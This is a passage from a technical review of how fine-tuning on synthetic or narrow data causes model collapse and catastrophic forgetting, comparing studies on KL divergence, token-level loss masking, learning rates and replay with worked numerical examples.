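Different definitions of collapse also explain some of the disagreement about how much synthetic data is safe. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result, strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the finding that accumulating data keeps error bounded, because error can stay within a bound even after it stops falling.

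Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely under realistic conditions, but that the loss of rare material is a real problem. Those conditions are those of pretraining on web text, so the conclusion offers limited reassurance about fine-tuning on a small file. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also co-wrote both papers on accumulation, so the three sources are not independent.

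One of their calculations does apply to trivial data. If each generation resamples a list of D items, the expected number of generations until only one distinct item remains is proportional to D · H, where H is the entropy of the original list. This number is extremely large for web text. For the "42" file, H is zero, so the data has collapsed completely before any model trains on it, and a loss of ability after that run would need another explanation.

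### Evidence from fine-tuning chat models

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tested whether repeated training on generated text erodes factual knowledge. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, and 8,000 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens. In each generation, the previous model's continuations made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the training text. Each generation trained for half an epoch, or about 1,000 updates, for up to 15 generations. They measured factual knowledge with 100 questions from each of five MMLU subjects.

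Accuracy fell sooner when the share of generated text was higher. With 25% or 50% generated text, the model kept giving short, confident answers as more of them became wrong. When asked why the Spanish came to America, it first chose territorial expansion, the correct answer, with a probability of 0.999. By generation 4 of the 50% chain, it chose escape from oppression with a probability of 0.928. With 100% generated text, accuracy eventually dropped to 28% or less, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the answers became gibberish. The model's continuations of ordinary passages were still fluent at generation 5, but by generation 8 it kept repeating "neighboring kingdoms".

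The experiment lacks a chain with no generated text. Fifteen rounds of fine-tuning on fragments of real Wikipedia articles might also make a chat model worse at exam questions. The comparison between 25%, 50% and 100% generated text suggests that generated text adds to the damage, but it cannot show how much would have occurred without it. The reported results are also inconsistent. One set of statistics gives a mean accuracy of 0.72, while the plot of the same experiment stays near or below 0.35, and one table lists two different answers from the untouched model to the same question.

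The chains are also weak evidence about the effect of a single round. In a follow-up on world religions, accuracy fell by 0.84 percentage points per generation with general Wikipedia text and by 0.05 with passages on religion. A loss of under one point is far too small to detect with 100 questions.

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* is more relevant because it examines one round. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with LoRA for three epochs on about 13,500 questions from Dolly, a dataset with human-written answers. The questions stayed the same, but the answers came from people, a single Llama model, or four different models that each answered a quarter of the questions. The table below shows the results for the 8B model. A judge model rated responses to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the last two columns show the share rated 4 or 5. A jailbreak is text added to a request to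 trick the model into complying.

| Author of the answers | Perplexity on human answers | Lexical diversity within responses | Harmful responses, plain requests | Harmful responses, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.33 | 75.1 | 1.3% | 38.0% |
| The 8B model itself | 11.04 | 73.1 | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Four small models | 6.88 | 75.5 | 2.1% | 59.4% |
| People | 4.34 | 76.6 | 47.2% | 54.5% |

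One round of training on its own answers raised the 8B model's perplexity on human text by about a third and slightly reduced the variety of its vocabulary. Semantic diversity did not change significantly. The 70B model's perplexity barely changed after training on its own answers, going from 5.94 to 5.86, but rose to 6.88 after training on the weaker 8B model's answers.

The comparison with human data is less controlled. The test answers came from the same collection as the human training answers, so the model trained on human answers had an advantage in style. Human answers were also shorter, averaging 79 tokens against 248 for the 8B model's, so the runs differed in the amount of training text as well as its source.

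Loss of variety and loss of refusals did not go together. The model trained on human answers was the best at predicting human text but by far the worst at refusing plain harmful requests. Its responses to those requests were poor, scoring 2.79 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.92 for the model trained on its own answers. Even so, a training file that shows no sign of causing collapse may still weaken refusals.

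Average scores can also hide some of the damage to reasoning. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) broke down Llama 3 8B's performance on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by the skills the problems require. Repeatedly training the model on its own synthetic data strengthened the skills it was already good at and weakened those it was poor at.

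### What to check before training

An experimenter should first establish what produced the questions and what produced the answers, since the sources may differ. The word "synthetic" is too broad to identify them. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) uses it for anything an automated process produces, including the output of a script that calculates sums correctly. The paper identifies closed-loop training, in which a model mostly recycles its own output without an outside signal, as the case that fails. Checking generated answers with a calculator would supply such a signal but would not make the questions more varied.

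The number of model generations behind the data also matters. A script's output counts as zero generations, a teacher model's answers as one, and the answers of a student trained on those as two. For a commercial teacher this count is a minimum, because its own training data may include text from earlier models. The experimenter should also record whether each generation's data replaced the earlier data or was added to it.

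Model-written data can lack variety before fine-tuning begins, even in the first generation. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes how a model that writes a dataset in hundreds of separate batches keeps returning to the same likely ideas because it has no memory of earlier batches. A higher temperature varies the wording but does not directly control which ideas the model chooses. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a pretraining dataset of 486 billion tokens. Its developers had models rephrase existing web documents instead of answering one fixed prompt many times, and combined the results with original web text.

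A simple test is to compare the number of distinct words in the training file and in human text on the same task, using equal numbers of tokens. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, the fitted curves for vocabulary growth imply that a million tokens would contain about 64,000 distinct words in human answers and 43,000 in answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Repeated n-grams and duplicate questions are also worth counting.

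Filtering can help when the file is narrow. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B over six generations and selected training text by its entropy rate, a measure of how unpredictable text is given what came before. This increased the number of distinct three-word sequences by 42% and the vocabulary by 30%, while selecting text by a model's own probabilities brought no significant benefit. Entropy rate measures variety, not quality, so a file of random three-digit numbers would score well. The filter also cannot add material that the generating model never wrote, so the only remedy for a file with one constant answer is to generate new data.

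## Why training on one narrow task changes other abilities

Fine-tuning on even a varied, well-written dataset can damage abilities unrelated to its contents. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B scored 49.9 on a set of hard mathematics problems before fine-tuning and 24.5 after one epoch on 5,000 synthetic news stories, which described changes in the world and taught no mathematics. Researchers disagree about what determines the size of such a loss, but their explanations all start from the fact that different tasks share the same weights, which is also why small networks forgot sums they had learned earlier.

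### Shared weights

The fine-tuning loss is a sum over only the tokens of the training answers. Two models that both give "42" a probability of 0.99 have the same loss on the "42" file, even if one can still solve competition problems and the other can't. During pretraining, the loss covered mathematics, essays and code together, so an update that ruined the model's ability in one of these areas would raise the loss. Fine-tuning removes that check unless the experimenter replaces it with something such as replay or a penalty on KL divergence. Refusals depend on the same weights, and the fine-tuning loss doesn't measure them either.

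After training on the news stories, the models declined most in mathematics, coding and following instructions, while their scores on MuSR, another reasoning test, held up. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* suggests that the abilities a model acquires after pretraining are more brittle than those it acquires during pretraining.

### The gradient for one token

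A model first computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u)

The loss on a target token y is −ln p(y). Its gradient is p(y) − 1 with respect to the target's score and p(v) with respect to the score of any other token v. Training therefore raises the target's score and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability.

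| Probability of the target | Loss in nats | Gradient on the target's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | −0.999 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The loss keeps growing as the target becomes less probable, but the gradient on its score never goes below −1. The loss is 2.3 nats higher for a target with a probability of 0.001 than for one with a probability of 0.01, but the gradient is almost the same, at −0.999 versus −0.99.

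Training on one task can change other abilities because they share weights. Suppose that raising one weight by 1 raises the score of "42" by 2 on the training sum, and also raises the score of some token by 0.5 on an unrelated question. If the target "42" has a probability of 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1 (far larger than in practice), one update raises the weight by 0.1 × 0.99 × 2, or about 0.2. The token's score on the unrelated question then rises by 0.1. If "42" already has a probability of 0.99, that score rises by only 0.001. A real model has billions of weights, and their side effects can add up or cancel. The damage therefore depends on how strongly training pushes up the target's score and on how much the training prompt and the other task rely on the same weights in the same way.

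The formula also implies that a dataset with one constant answer produces its largest gradients in the first few updates, and that these are large only if the model initially gives the answer a low probability. No experiment cited here has tested this. In a batch of 32 copies of the "43" exercise, all 32 gradients are identical, so their average is as large as the gradient from a single copy. The gradients shrink as the probability of "43" rises.

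The random-number file changes the model less steadily, even though its loss also starts near 7. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the 900 numbers, each of which is a single token, a batch of 32 different numbers pushes the scores in 32 directions at once. The average gradient on the scores is then only about an eighth as long as in the "43" run. The next batch pushes towards other numbers and undoes part of the change. A high loss produces a strong, steady push only if the examples push the model towards the same output.

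By this reasoning, training on the "42" file should hardly change the model, unless the bare number is an unusual form of answer for it. A chat model that normally begins with "17 + 25 equals" might give "42" a probability of 0.01 as the first token, so the gradient is −0.99 even though the sum is right. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves something similar for a linear model that classifies inputs with one-token answers. Correct training answers can still cause forgetting if the model also has to fit the style of the new task, because learning the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers. A linear model is much simpler than a language model, but the proof's assumptions suit the "42" file well because the model has only style to learn from that file.

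### Distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, using supervised fine-tuning in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. When the two methods reached similar scores on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of the model's performance on six unrelated benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it substantially.

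The best predictor of capability loss was the KL divergence D(π ‖ θ) between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on prompts from the new task. This is convenient because experimenters always have those prompts but can never list everything the model could do before fine-tuning.

Most of the evidence comes from a small image task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-layer network to label pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at labelling clothing. During fine-tuning, a digit's label counted as correct if both were even or both were odd. The network could therefore reach perfect accuracy with many different labellings, some much closer than others to what it already did.

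A worked example shows how much the labelling matters. Before fine-tuning, the network had learned to spread its answers over all the labels of the right parity, so it should give each of the five even labels a probability of about 0.2 when shown a 6. One of the supervised runs labelled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1". If the fine-tuned network gives "0" a probability of 0.96 and the other four even labels 0.01 each, then

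D(π ‖ θ) = 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.96) + 0.8 · ln(0.2/0.01) ≈ 2.1 nats

The network was already fully accurate on this picture, so all of that movement was unnecessary. Training on labels drawn evenly from the five would have given a divergence of zero.

In the image task, a single curve related forgetting to KL divergence for both training methods, with an R² of 0.96 (an R² of 1 would mean that the curve fitted every run exactly). The size of the weight changes gave an R² of 0.34 to 0.58, depending on the measure, and changes in the network's internal activations gave 0.52 to 0.55. The opposite direction of KL, D(θ ‖ π), reached 0.93, so Shenfeld and colleagues' claim that no alternative approached the direction they used is too strong. In the language models, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

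In the most persuasive test, the researchers calculated, for each picture, the fully accurate set of label probabilities closest to the original network's, and drew the training labels from it. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another run, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. Both results suggest that the training answers matter more than the algorithm.

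Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model because the model learns from answers it already gives. Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.3, another correct answer 0.1, and wrong answers 0.6 in total. Keeping only the correct samples changes the first two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which preserves their three-to-one ratio. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other fully accurate distribution is closer to the original in KL divergence. They also prove that training converges to the closest solution, but only under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet, so this result is an idealisation for language models.

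*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found a similar pattern for safety. Among models fine-tuned on GSM8K with a wide range of settings, those that had moved further from their starting point, measured by KL divergence per token, scored lower on both safety and helpfulness.

A correlation between KL and forgetting does not explain why changing a model's outputs on one task should disrupt another, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how much a model can forget an earlier task, but that limit depends on KL measured on the earlier task. Staying close to the original model on new data protects old abilities only if the two kinds of data are similar. A file with one addition question is very different from essays, so training on it could change the model's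 outputs a lot on that question and hardly at all on essays, or the reverse.

### Weaker support from other experiments

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's Countdown score by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised its Countdown score by 60.4 points and did not lower its average on the other tasks.

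The evidence for the KL law is weaker. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would have an R² of about 0.27. Qwen2.5 1.5B had a KL of only 3.0 after training on its own correct answers to MMLU questions, yet it lost 14 points on other tasks. Llama 3.2 1B had a KL of 70.6 after reinforcement learning on Countdown and lost nothing. Answer length may explain part of the mismatch, because the KL values for Countdown are many times larger than those for MMLU, as they would be if they were totals over longer answers. But length doesn't explain why Llama, when trained on MMLU, lost more from its own answers (34.6 points) than from a larger model's (28.9), even though its own answers produced a smaller KL. In these results, KL separates reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning quite well, but it is less useful for ranking supervised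 runs, which is what an experiment on trivial data needs.

A direct test is to penalise KL during fine-tuning and see whether the model forgets less. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, a KL penalty almost completely protected Qwen2.5 3B's mathematics score during training on the news stories. The score fell from 37.2 to 23.9 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 36.2 with the penalty. The penalty did not protect Llama 3.1 8B's ability to follow instructions, which fell from 85.3 to 68.1 without it and to 64.9 with it. These runs all used the learning rate that worked best for learning the new material, and the penalty might have helped more at a lower rate. Still, if KL on the training text were the whole cause of the forgetting, the penalty should have worked more consistently.

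Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy data. Training on answers the original model generated once, before fine-tuning, still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of every epoch largely prevented it. Dropping the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most of their runs. Joshi and colleagues dispute the on-policy explanation, as does *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), because the learning rate accounted for much of the difference in both papers' experiments.

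Chen and colleagues explain the on-policy effect with a simulation in which the model is a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training stretches the new curve towards the target and takes probability from the old one, which loses 0.12 of its overlap with its own target. Reinforcement learning moves the new curve and leaves the old one almost intact. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar result for mixtures, showing that the best solution for an objective like that of reinforcement learning keeps the full share of probability on the old behaviour. But if the simulated model has only one curve, reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting than supervised training. It also causes forgetting with two curves if the new task is far from anything the model already does.

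### Confident conflicts

Diao and colleagues trace the damage to particular tokens. They sort training tokens by the model's predictive entropy and by the probability it assigns to the target token. The examples in the table come from the addition and random-number files.

| | Target probable | Target improbable |
|---|---|---|
| **Low entropy** | The model is sure and the data agrees ("42") | Confident conflict ("43") |
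| **High entropy** | The model is unsure but leans towards the target | The model is unsure and the target is one of many options (a random number) |

A confident conflict, where the model strongly predicts one word but the training data contains another, can occur even when neither word is wrong. In the paper's example, the model would call a pictured object a ball, while the training data calls it a truncated icosahedron. Text the model generated itself contains few of these conflicts, because the model usually writes words to which it assigns high probability. Text from people or other models contains many more.

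Diao and colleagues tested whether these tokens cause forgetting by removing from the loss every token in the lowest 15% for both entropy and target probability. Forgetting almost disappeared. Removing the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their target probability, also protected general abilities but lowered the mathematics score to 65.6, below the model's 68.3 before fine-tuning, so the removed tokens must have contained something the model needed to learn.

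Their proposed method keeps every token but gives it a weight between 0 and 1:

L = −Σₜ (Hₜ / ln 20) · ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here Hₜ is the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens, and ln 20 is its maximum. Suppose the model gives "42" a probability of 0.99 and ten other numbers, including "43", 0.001 each. The entropy is about 0.08 nats, so the weight is 0.026, and the loss on "43" falls from 6.9 to 0.18. If the model gave 20 tokens equal probability, the weight would be 1 and the loss would stay the same.

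In the main experiment, three models were fine-tuned on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions written by a much larger model. The table gives the average of three general benchmarks: a test of following instructions, a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and MMLU.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With a KL penalty | With entropy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.1 | 76.5 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
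| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 76.6 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 72.7 |

Qwen3-4B lost 4.6 points with ordinary training and 1.0 with the new loss function, and its mathematics average was almost the same in both runs (69.4 and 69.3). Most of the 4.6 points came from the Chinese test, where the score fell by 10.7. MMLU fell by only 0.6 and instruction following by 1.5, so the 4.6-point drop is a poor measure of changes in general knowledge. GLM4-9B still lost 3.9 points with entropy weights, so well over half of its forgetting remains unexplained. The KL penalty helped only one of the three models.

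Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the gradient, which they say is very large in a conflict, when the model is confident in a different token, and smaller when the model is unsure. The single-token formula only partly supports this. If the target has a probability of 0.01, the gradient on its score is −0.99 whether one rival token holds the other 0.99 or 99 rivals hold 0.01 each. When the rivals' scores are included, the gradient is only about 1.4 times as large in the conflict. A more plausible explanation is that in a conflict, nearly all of the downward push falls on one prediction that the model had good reason to be sure of, and other tasks may rely on whatever produced that prediction.

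The method is unsuitable for data meant to overturn a belief, as its developers point out. It would suppress almost the entire training signal from the "43" file. If the damage from that file disappeared under the new loss, that might be because the model had learned nothing.

### Surprising tokens

A simpler explanation leaves out entropy and attributes forgetting to all improbable tokens. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, started from the observation that models forget less when they train on their own answers. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, Llama 3 8B's own correct answers had an average perplexity of 1.16 under that model, compared with 4.83 for the reference answers. To test whether perplexity was responsible, Wu and colleagues trained on the reference answers but excluded from the loss every token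 with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4). The model still read the excluded tokens as context.

After ordinary fine-tuning on MBPP, Llama's average score on other tasks fell by 34.7% of its original value. With masking, it fell by 0.2%, while its score on the Python exercises rose by 3.2%. The experiments on Gemma 2 2B included more controls:

| Tokens masked | Change on other tasks | Change on Python exercises |
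|---|---|---|
| None | −38.2% | −25.2% |
| A random 25% | −8.6% | −15.6% |
| The 25% with the lowest perplexity | −7.9% | −18.7% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 (6% of tokens) | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Perplexity above 2.5 (24% of tokens) | +0.4% | 0.0% |

Masking the surprising tokens worked best, but masking random tokens, or even the least surprising ones, removed more than three quarters of the loss on other tasks. Surprise can't be the full explanation, since a random mask leaves about three quarters of the surprising tokens in place. The unmasked run may simply have been unstable, as it also made Gemma much worse at the exercises it was training on. The best evidence that surprise matters is in the fourth row, where masking only the 6% of tokens with probabilities below 0.001 helped more than masking a random 25%. Those probabilities are about as low as that of "43" in the addition file.

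Wu and colleagues link the benefit to smaller weight changes. The total change in Llama's weights was 17.8 with the reference answers and 0.55 with masking, but their Gemma results don't fit this explanation. Training on reference answers that the model had rephrased changed the weights slightly more than training on the originals (5.8 compared with 5.7), yet performance on other tasks fell by only 3.2% instead of 38.2%. Shenfeld and colleagues also found weight change to be a poor predictor, and when Joshi and colleagues tracked it during training, it did not predict which runs would forget catastrophically. In a more convincing comparison, Wu and colleagues used dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining training, to keep Llama's weight changes on the unmasked answers nearly as small as with masking. Performance on other tasks still fell by between 3.5% and 11.2%, while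 it rose by 1.9% in the masked run.

Training a model on its own answers also protects its other abilities less reliably than these results suggest. Llama 3 8B lost nothing on other tasks after training on its own Python answers, whereas the smaller models in Chen and colleagues' experiments lost up to 34.6 points after training on theirs. The two studies differed in tasks, models and training settings, including a higher learning rate for Chen and colleagues' small models. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Llama 3.1 8B forgot slightly more after training on its own rephrasings of the news stories than after training on the originals.

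Other evidence contradicts the perplexity explanation more directly. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* found that the perplexity of another model's answers was only weakly correlated with the damage they caused, and that lists of three-digit numbers did much less harm than chat answers despite having higher perplexity. Both findings would make sense if the only harmful tokens are those that contradict a confident prediction by the model, since the model has no confident prediction for an arbitrary number. Average perplexity would then predict damage poorly because it also counts tokens that are merely hard to predict.

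### Predictions for trivial data

None of these experiments used a file with one constant answer, so the predictions in the table are inferences about relative damage, with other settings equal. The colour file is a new example that repeats the prompt "Name a colour" thousands of times, always with the answer "blue".

| File | If KL on the training prompt matters | If confident conflicts matter | If all surprising tokens matter |
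|---|---|---|---|
| "42", from a model that usually gives the bare number | Very little | Very little | Very little |
| "42", from a model that usually writes a sentence | Much | Much | Much |
| "43" | Much | Much | Much |
| "Name a colour", always "blue" | Much | Little | Some |
| "Give a three-digit number", random answer | Little, if the model's guesses were already varied | Little | Much |

The addition files cannot distinguish between the three explanations, but the other two files can. The number lists did little harm, which is evidence against the idea that every surprising token causes damage. The colour file separates KL from conflict. If the model initially gives five colours a probability of 0.2 each, "blue" does not contradict a confident prediction, yet training the model to say only "blue" moves it by about 2 nats. The digit experiment was similar when every even digit was labelled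 "0", and the network forgot more than it did with the ideal labels. Forgetting therefore did not require confident conflicts, at least in that small network.

The length of the run may also matter. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that when models are fine-tuned on a narrower range of data, their outputs change quickly, while their internal representations drift slowly as noise from the updates accumulates. If the answer is always the same, the outputs could adapt within the first few dozen of 600 updates, and the rest would add only drift. Saving the model at several early points would help separate the two effects.

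None of the three explanations depends on whether an answer is true. Training a model to give a correct answer in an unfamiliar form can change it as much as training it to give a false answer. If a model assigns 99% probability to opening with a sentence, or to the sum being 42, reversing either preference changes the log-probability by about 4.5 nats. A comparison of the "42" and "43" runs therefore needs a record of how probable each answer was before training, including its first token and the marker that ends it.

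## How training settings change the damage

The same dataset can do almost no harm or a great deal, depending on the training settings. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B for two epochs on about 4,000 examples of tool use, where the model must pick a software tool and fill in its inputs. The two runs in the table differ only in learning rate and batch size.

| Test | Before | Rate 0.00001, batch 16 | Rate 0.00005, batch 64 |
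|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 41.2 | 66.3 | 67.4 |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 65.0 | 63.5 | 54.3 |
| Following instructions | 73.3 | 69.9 | 40.1 |
| Writing code | 64.0 | 61.2 | 47.4 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.6 | 70.5 |

The gentler run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use and 9.27 points higher on the general benchmarks. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. An experimenter who chose settings by the tool-use score alone would have picked the harmful run, and might then have reported that training on tool-use data lowers a model's general ability by 10.7 points, when the drop from the same data in the gentler run was 1.4 points.

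The harmful run made fewer updates than the gentler run, about 126 compared with about 506. Multiplying updates by learning rate gives 0.0063 for the harmful run and 0.0051 for the gentler one, so the runs differed much more in the size of each step than in the total length of all the steps. In a wider sweep, higher learning rates consistently increased forgetting. Smaller batches were generally as good as or better than larger ones, as long as the learning rate stayed below the level at which severe forgetting began.

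Settings that damage earlier abilities can also produce smaller gains on the new task. When Joshi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions at a learning rate of 0.00005 with batches of 128, it gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 on other tasks. At 0.00001 with batches of 16, it gained 12.1 points on MMLU and lost nothing on the other tasks. The training loss did not predict which runs would cause severe forgetting, so an experimenter has to test the earlier abilities directly.

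### Choosing settings for two goals

Joshi and colleagues propose choosing settings by the sum of two changes in accuracy:

U = Δ(new task) + Δ(earlier abilities)

On a set of chemistry questions, this rule selected a run that gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, so U was 33.2. Choosing by the chemistry score alone selected a run that gained 2.2 points more but also lost 7.1 points more, which lowered U to 28.3. The paper's alternative rule is to set a limit on forgetting, such as 2 points, and choose the run with the largest gain within that limit.

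Good training settings cannot always limit forgetting without losing much of the gain. On questions from the American bar exam, supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points but caused 9.9 points of forgetting. Among runs with no more than 2 points of forgetting, the best gained only 7.3.

Neither rule suits an experiment on trivial data. A model that already answers "42" can't improve by training on it, so the first rule selects the run that damaged the model least, and a learning rate of zero would score at least as well as any run that lost capability. The rules help someone who wants a usable model, but measuring how harmful a dataset is requires the results at every setting.

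### Is off-policy data to blame?

Chen and colleagues cited heavy forgetting in supervised runs as evidence that off-policy data is the cause. Joshi and colleagues repeated four of these comparisons, changing only the learning rate and batch size of the supervised runs. The table gives the change in earlier abilities, in points.

| Model and training task | Supervised, original settings | Supervised, gentler settings | Reinforcement learning |
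|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | −33.0 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | −25.9 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | −24.0 | −2.7 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, following instructions | −20.8 | −3.9 | −0.3 |

The training data was equally off-policy in both supervised columns, so off-policy data alone cannot explain losses of 20 to 33 points. The smaller model still forgot less with reinforcement learning, and on-policy data may explain that remaining difference.

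On-policy training also gave better results on the bar exam. Joshi and colleagues tested self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answer. A slowly updated copy of the model, which also sees the reference answer, supplies target probabilities for each token. Self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, a larger gain and a smaller loss than with supervised fine-tuning. It also worked across a wider range of learning rates without severe forgetting. On-policy training therefore seems to reduce the harm from poorly chosen settings, though self-distillation also caused severe forgetting at high learning rates.

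### Why larger steps do more harm

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on conversations with an assistant. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal activations had rotated further from the original model's. Comparing runs at the same loss removes the objection that a higher rate simply teaches the model more.

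Within a single update, rotation grows roughly in proportion to the step's length, but each increase in length lowers the loss by less. Suppose a step of length 1 lowers the loss by 0.10 and a step of length 2 lowers it by 0.16. Lowering the loss by 1.6 then takes 16 short steps with a total length of 16, or 10 long steps with a total length of 20. The long steps cause a quarter more rotation for the same reduction in loss.

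Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting only up to a point. Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-parameter language models on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at different learning rates until they all reached the same loss. Below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of updates without further reducing forgetting. A learning-rate sweep should therefore extend low enough for the damage to level off, because any damage that remains needs another remedy or explanation.

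### Models that are harder to fine-tune

Damage that persists at low rates may happen because the model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues compared a small model trained on 20 tokens per parameter with one trained on 17,000. With a penalty on changes to its earlier predictions, the lightly trained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained model had to get worse at one language to improve at the other. A lack of room is unlikely to explain damage from the "42" file, which takes almost no capacity to store.

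Long pretraining also makes larger models more fragile. Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-1B's pretraining (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, ICML 2025). The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning. After both were fine-tuned on the same conversations, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on ARC science questions. The researchers chose the learning rate for each checkpoint that gave the best score on the fine-tuning task.

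In another experiment, they used no fine-tuning data and instead added random noise to the weights of small models trained for different lengths of time. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in the models that had trained for longer, so part of the fragility comes from the starting model rather than the fine-tuning data.

Rofin and colleagues attribute this fragility to lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which leaves the model at a sharper point, where the loss rises steeply if the weights move. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports a role for sharpness, reporting that small models pretrained with a method that seeks flatter points forgot less when fine-tuned to the same performance. Limited capacity could also contribute. The same file and settings can cause different amounts of damage in different starting checkpoints.

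### Replay and self-generated text

Replay adds a term to the training loss:

L = L(new data) + λ · L(replay text)

The weight λ sets how strongly training protects earlier behaviour. Marek and colleagues tested this on a model with 205 million parameters, pretrained on web text and fine-tuned on mathematical text. Replaying the original pretraining text greatly reduced forgetting, and replaying text the model had generated worked equally well. Replay also let small models train at high learning rates without the forgetting that such rates otherwise cause.

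Self-generated text works because of what its loss measures. If the original model π wrote the text, the average loss of the fine-tuned model θ on it is

E[−log θ(x)] = H(π) + D(π ‖ θ)

The entropy H(π) does not change during training, so lowering this loss lowers the KL divergence from the original model. The loss is lowest at θ = π, where the trained model matches the original.

Replaying text from another source can pull the model away from its original predictions. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and replayed another model's pretraining data in place of Llama's own. Ordinary training on this substitute text caused more forgetting than no replay at all. Suppose the original model gives a word a probability of 0.2 in some context, but the substitute text uses it 60% of the time. Ordinary training pulls the probability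 towards 0.6, while a KL penalty computed on the same text holds it at 0.2. In the Verilog experiment, this penalty almost eliminated forgetting. Most of the paper's other experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, so the Verilog result is the main evidence that replay works at a more practical size.

Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, also used self-generated text, which they produced by prompting the model with only the marker that opens a text. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics raised OLMo-1B's score on GSM8K from 1.6 to 29.5 but lowered its average on earlier abilities from 29.5 to 23.6. With self-generated text mixed in, the scores were 29.3 on GSM8K and 28.2 on earlier abilities. Real pretraining text did much worse, at 15.1 and 24.7, which conflicts with the finding by Marek and colleagues that the two kinds of text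 work equally well.

In *Talking to Yourself*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had each model write both questions and answers, then mixed these with an equal number of task examples. Full fine-tuning on the task examples alone lowered Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score from 75.8 to 51.5, while the mixture lowered it only to 68.2. Llama 3 8B's score on Chinese exam questions still fell from 39.0 to 29.8 with the mixture, so Sun and colleagues are too generous in describing the result as comparable to the original model.

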